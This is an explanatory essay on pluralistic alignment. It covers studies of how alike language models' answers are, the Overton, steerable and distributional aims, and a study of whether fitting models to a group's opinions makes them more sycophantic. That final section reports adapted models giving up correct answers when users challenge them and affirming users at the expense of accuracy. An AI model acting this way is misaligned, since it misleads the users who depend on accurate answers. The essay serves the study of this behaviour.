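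In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, including requests for slogans, stories and ideas. They generated 50 replies per request from each model and converted every reply to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. In 79 percent of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

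These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two replies to the same request are when they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using replies from 43 of the original study's models. For example, they compared replies that describe time as a river with replies that describe it as a thief.

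| Pairs of replies | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| To the same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| To the same request, all pairs | – | 61% |

The last figure comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs of replies to the same request are therefore two to three times as likely to have a similarity above 0.8 as pairs that express different ideas, so some convergence remains. But an average similarity of 0.71 between two models is no higher than the typical similarity of two different ideas. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* also states that its comparison with unrelated replies is not a matched baseline.

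Another of the original results shows that the models are not interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues pooled all 25 models' replies to a request and found that the 50 most similar replies came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would have come from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable, and from one if the models had nothing in common.

Neither study compares the models with people. In replies from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of metaphors about time used a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies in a small pilot but discarded them, suspecting that language models had written most of them. The best evidence that models agree more than people do is therefore the study by Zhang and colleagues, which covers two broad dimensions of values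 rather than opinions in general.

### Three aims for an assistant

If one model answers millions of people, it doesn't follow that its answers should divide as theirs do. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model could represent people who disagree:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
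- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a stated perspective, such as a political philosophy or the views of a group.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

Only distributional pluralism requires the spread that this literature measures. For a population $G$, a question $x$ and every answer $y$, it requires

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

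If asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, an Overton-pluralistic assistant would give the reasons for each answer, and could give the same reply every time. A steerable assistant would argue for whichever side the user asked for. A distributional assistant matched to Americans would answer "a strong economy" 41 percent of the time, the share of Americans who chose it, while one matched to Russians would do so 83 percent of the time.

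A multiple-choice test can be a poor measure of the first two assistants. It gives an Overton-pluralistic assistant no way to present several answers, and it does not test steering unless it states a perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism, since longer replies often include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives, without the community models that Modular Pluralism combines.

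### Why proportions suit a simulator better than an adviser

A simulated survey needs answers in the right proportions because the researcher looks at all of them together, but a person who asks for advice sees only one. If the assistant matched to Americans gave "a good democracy" in the other 59 of 100 conversations, a user who asked twice would get two different answers 48 percent of the time. Each reply would also look like considered advice, and the user couldn't tell that it had been chosen at random.

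Random replies can serve users worse than a fixed reply. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss, where some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. Suppose 30 percent want the religious reply and the rest want the secular one. As with matching individual survey answers, always giving the more popular reply suits more people (70 percent) than drawing replies in proportion (58 percent). Random replies do give the religious reply to 30 percent of the people who want it, while the fixed reply gives it to none of them. A chatbot that asked, or used what the person had already said, could suit nearly everyone.

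Sorensen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations, piloting surveys and studying culture, but consider it unsuitable for customer support and other settings that require tight control. They associate Overton pluralism with advice, where seeing several judgments could encourage a user to deliberate. Personalization counts as steerable pluralism.

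Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and a broad label such as a nationality can hide differences among the people it describes. Santurkar and colleagues warn that steering could also deepen polarization and create echo chambers. A list of reasonable answers can create false balance by giving a marginal position as much space as a widely held or well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. An assistant could then report that 41 percent of Americans chose the economy without picking its own answer at random. They caution that models are not good at this. In Meister and colleagues' tests, the percentages that models wrote missed the real distributions by more than 0.2 on average, which supports the caution for questions where a model has no survey to consult.

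### Prejudice, error and minority views

Santurkar and colleagues built a test set that made opinion matching easy to measure, but they warn developers not to optimise for it. A model that reproduced human opinions perfectly would also reproduce human biases, and a close match to a group with racist views would be undesirable. One set of default answers also cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

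Matching also requires choosing a population. A polling firm can name the people it wants to simulate, but a general chatbot has users in many countries, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution it should follow. For many open-ended questions, no survey has recorded how often people give each answer. Where a survey exists, a model that matches it will repeat an opinion more often the more common it is, even if the opinion is harmful.

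On factual questions, agreement with the evidence matters more than agreement with the public. If 20 percent of a population believes a false claim about a medicine, a model that matched the population's spread when giving advice would repeat the claim to one user in five. But a model used to predict how the public would answer a survey about the medicine should reproduce the error, because the researcher wants to know what people believe, including their mistakes.

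Sorensen and colleagues try to separate facts from opinions by distinguishing correct answers from reasonable ones, but their definitions don't fully succeed. An answer can count as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. It can count as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A common error or prejudice could therefore qualify just because it is popular. The definition of a reasonable answer allows further restrictions, such as safety rules, but someone has to choose those too.

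One argument for matching a population's spread is that it keeps minority views from disappearing. If 30 percent of people hold a view and the model always gives the majority's answer, the view never appears in the replies. It can then disappear from the training data too. When Zhang and colleagues generated four replies to a request independently, the set included a reply with traditional values only 15 percent of the time. People who rate a set without a traditional reply can't show that they would have preferred one, so a model trained on their ratings can't learn that preference.

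The models could still produce the missing views. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 percent, and the share with a reply that emphasised security rose from 30 to 53 percent. Training on these sets taught models all four kinds of values better than training on independent replies from 21 models. The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons.

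This evidence supports continuing to give minority answers, which is a weaker requirement than matching their exact share. A long reply can include a minority view every time, but a short one, such as a single metaphor or a name for a character, has room for only one answer, so variety has to come from differences between conversations. Even then, a researcher can want variety without wanting the population's proportions, and rewording the request may provide some variety. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable metaphors from 48 percent to 34 or 35 percent, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

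### Fitting a group's answers and agreeing with users

Training a model on a group's opinions could also make it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Training on replies that people prefer can have this effect. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether fitting a model to a group's answers does too, in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*.

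They adapted four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 US groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They adapted each model to each group in three separate ways, with a persona prompt, with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which made 156 versions. The training data came from OpinionQA questions rewritten as chat messages. In each DPO pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for another. They then compared the adapted versions with the original models on seven measures of sycophancy.

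Some measures recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a factual question when the user challenged it. Others used 200 Reddit posts about conflicts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An automated judge rated, among other things, how warmly the model affirmed the poster. No test message named the group, and the trained versions ran without a persona, so any change had to come from the training.

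The results varied by group and by measure and did not show a general rise in sycophancy. Many changes cancelled out in an overall average. The clearest contrast was between the parties. The table shows averages across the four models after DPO.

| | Fitted to Democrats | Fitted to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the group's most common answer, before training | 40% | 35% |
| Chose the group's most common answer, after training | 53% | 42% |
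| Affirmation of the user, from 1 to 5 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| Correct answers changed to wrong ones when challenged | 10% | 13% |

All four models fitted to Republicans showed less affirmation than the original models, while three of the four fitted to Democrats showed more. The models fitted to Democrats also abandoned fewer correct answers than the originals. The same amount of training improved the match with Democrats' opinions nearly twice as much as the match with Republicans' opinions.

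A reply can be more affirming without being more deferential. In one post, a father would not let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. The version of one model fitted to Democrats questioned his decision but called him a concerned parent, while the version fitted to Republicans supported it in cooler language. The first reply scored higher for affirmation even though it agreed with him less. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that some of the shifts reflect opinions carried over from the training data.

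The training method also mattered. When users doubted a correct answer or suggested a wrong one, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points in the fine-tuned versions, 5.1 in the DPO versions and 4.1 with persona prompts. Fine-tuning made every version hedge less in its replies to the Reddit posts, but nearly all of them accepted the author's account of the conflict more readily than the original model did. A single sycophancy score would combine these changes and could make a version look almost unchanged.

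Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some differences between groups may be due to chance in training. Their data also omits disagreement within each group, because every preferred reply supports the group's most common answer. The study therefore tests a form of steerable pluralism, and training on the full distribution of a group's answers could affect sycophancy differently.
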